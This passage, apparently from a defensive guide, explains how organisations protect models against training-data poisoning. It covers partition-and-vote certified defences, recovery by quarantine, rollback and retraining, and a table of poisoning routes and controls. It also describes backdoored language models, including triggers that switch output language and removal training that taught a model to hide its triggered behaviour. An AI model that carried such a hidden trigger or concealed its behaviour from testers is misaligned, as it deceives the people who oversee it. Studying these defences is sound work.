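Suppose the mail company trains 251 models, and for a certain message 161 vote "spam" and 90 vote "not spam". An attacker who inserts or removes one record affects only one model. If that model switches sides, one verdict loses a vote and the other gains one, so the gap shrinks by at most two. The verdict is therefore safe against

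(161 − 90) / 2 = 35.5

which rounds down to 35 changes. After 35 changes the vote is at worst 126 to 125, and one more could reverse it. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. The guarantee therefore covers any 17 alterations. If the company assigned records by the message alone and ignored the label, a changed label would affect only one model, and the guarantee would cover 35 of those.

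The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker chooses the records, and the company doesn't have to find the poisoned ones. It requires training to be deterministic, so that the same records always produce the same model. It ensures only that the attack doesn't change the models' verdict, which may be wrong even without an attack. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that such methods also cover backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

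The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, Levine and Feizi got 70.2% accuracy with 50 models and 55.7% with 250. With 50 models, at least half of the test images were safe against nine insertions or removals of training images. On handwritten digits, which are easier to recognise, 1,200 models reached 95.9% accuracy, and at least half of the test images were safe against 448 such changes.

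At the mail company, each of the 251 models would train on about 400 messages. If a supplier had 100 messages in the training set, about two-thirds of the models would not be trained on any of them. Even a unanimous vote would be safe against only 125 changes, far fewer than the spammer's 1,000 reports. Protecting against all 1,000 would take more than 2,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 messages.

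The company could improve on this by assigning all reports from one account to the same model. The 40 accounts could then affect at most 40 models, however many reports they sent, and any verdict with a gap of more than 80 votes would be safe. The spammer could respond by opening more accounts, so the company would also have to make accounts harder to obtain.

Later methods divide the data differently. Bagging trains models on random subsets that may overlap, and its guarantees are probabilistic. Finite aggregation extends Levine and Feizi's scheme. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote training is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the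 most data-efficient learner.

The method is hard to apply to large language models. A developer would have to train hundreds of them on separate parts of the data, then run them all for every answer. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers, whereas two good replies to an open question may have no sentence in common. Protecting against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack would take more than 500 models, even if they all agreed. Vassilev and colleagues do list a certified defence for the narrower task of classifying text or images from a few examples.

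### Quarantine, rollback and retraining

Some poisoning will get past these controls, so the company also needs a plan for recovery. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop all adversarial prompts, which get a chatbot to break its rules. Vassilev therefore recommends constant testing, continuous updates and quick recovery. The proof does not cover poisoning, but a company that retrains every week also needs to recover quickly.

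Quarantine means the company stops training on suspect records but keeps them as evidence. The company could also hold all new user reports for two weeks before using them. This would give it time to notice a burst of reports or receive a complaint, but the filter would learn about new kinds of spam two weeks later.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier filter, is quick if the company has saved one, but the saved version must predate the first poisoned record, not just the first wrong verdict. In the twelve-week attack on the supplier, the last clean filter has not been trained on almost three months of new mail. The company could limit the damage by using the old filter only for the supplier's messages.

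The most thorough remedy is to retrain the filter from scratch without the suspect records. The company should also restore the supplier's missing invoices to the archive and test the new filter on that supplier's mail. If it has given the old filter to a subsidiary, the subsidiary needs a replacement too. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to track the data used to train each line of models, and this would help the company identify the affected copies.

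Pretraining a large language model again costs much more than retraining a mail filter, so its developer may prefer to repair the existing model. Vassilev and colleagues list fine-tuning and pruning, which removes parts of a network, among the options. Reese and colleagues conclude that such repairs can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be sure the model is completely clean. In earlier work they review, training meant to remove a backdoor sometimes taught the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger better, which hid the bad behaviour.

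Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger is not enough to stop the behaviour the trigger causes. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), triggers made language models switch to French or German. Some internal features detected the triggers almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did reduce it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a specialised training method that improved removal of triggered behaviour without knowledge of the trigger, though only in the models tested.

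### Routes and controls

The table compares controls whose usefulness depends on how the poison entered the training data. It omits subgroup tests and scans, which examine the finished model, and partition-and-vote training, which limits the effect of any changed record, because these apply however the poison got in.

| Route | Hash or signature | Access rule | Provenance record | Content check | Recovery |
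|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breached data store | Detects later changes | Blocks intruders without valid credentials | Helps date the breach | Second opinion on labels | Restore a copy older than the breach |
| Data altered during download | Detects the change if the hash arrives safely | No help | Identifies the download | Comparison with another copy | Download again over a secure connection |
| Web content changed after indexing | Detects it, along with harmless changes | No help | Identifies the domain | Comparison of image and caption | Remove the changed items |
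| Edit timed to a snapshot | No help | The site can delay or review edits | Identifies the edit | Comparison with a later version | Use the repaired article |
| Comment on somebody else's page | No help | The site can restrict comments | Can mark text as user-written | Stricter filter for user-written text | Remove the comments |
| New pages for crawlers | No help | No help | Identifies the site | Blocklist, or agreement between independent sites | Remove the site's pages |
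| False user feedback | No help | Limits on new accounts | Links reports to accounts | Batch test, or second opinion on labels | Retrain without those accounts' reports |
| Dishonest labelling | Detects changes to approved labels only | Approval by a second person | Identifies the labeller | Independent labelling | Relabel that person's records |
| Dataset poisoned by its publisher | No help | No help | Identifies the publisher | Outlier filter and sample review | Retrain without the dataset |
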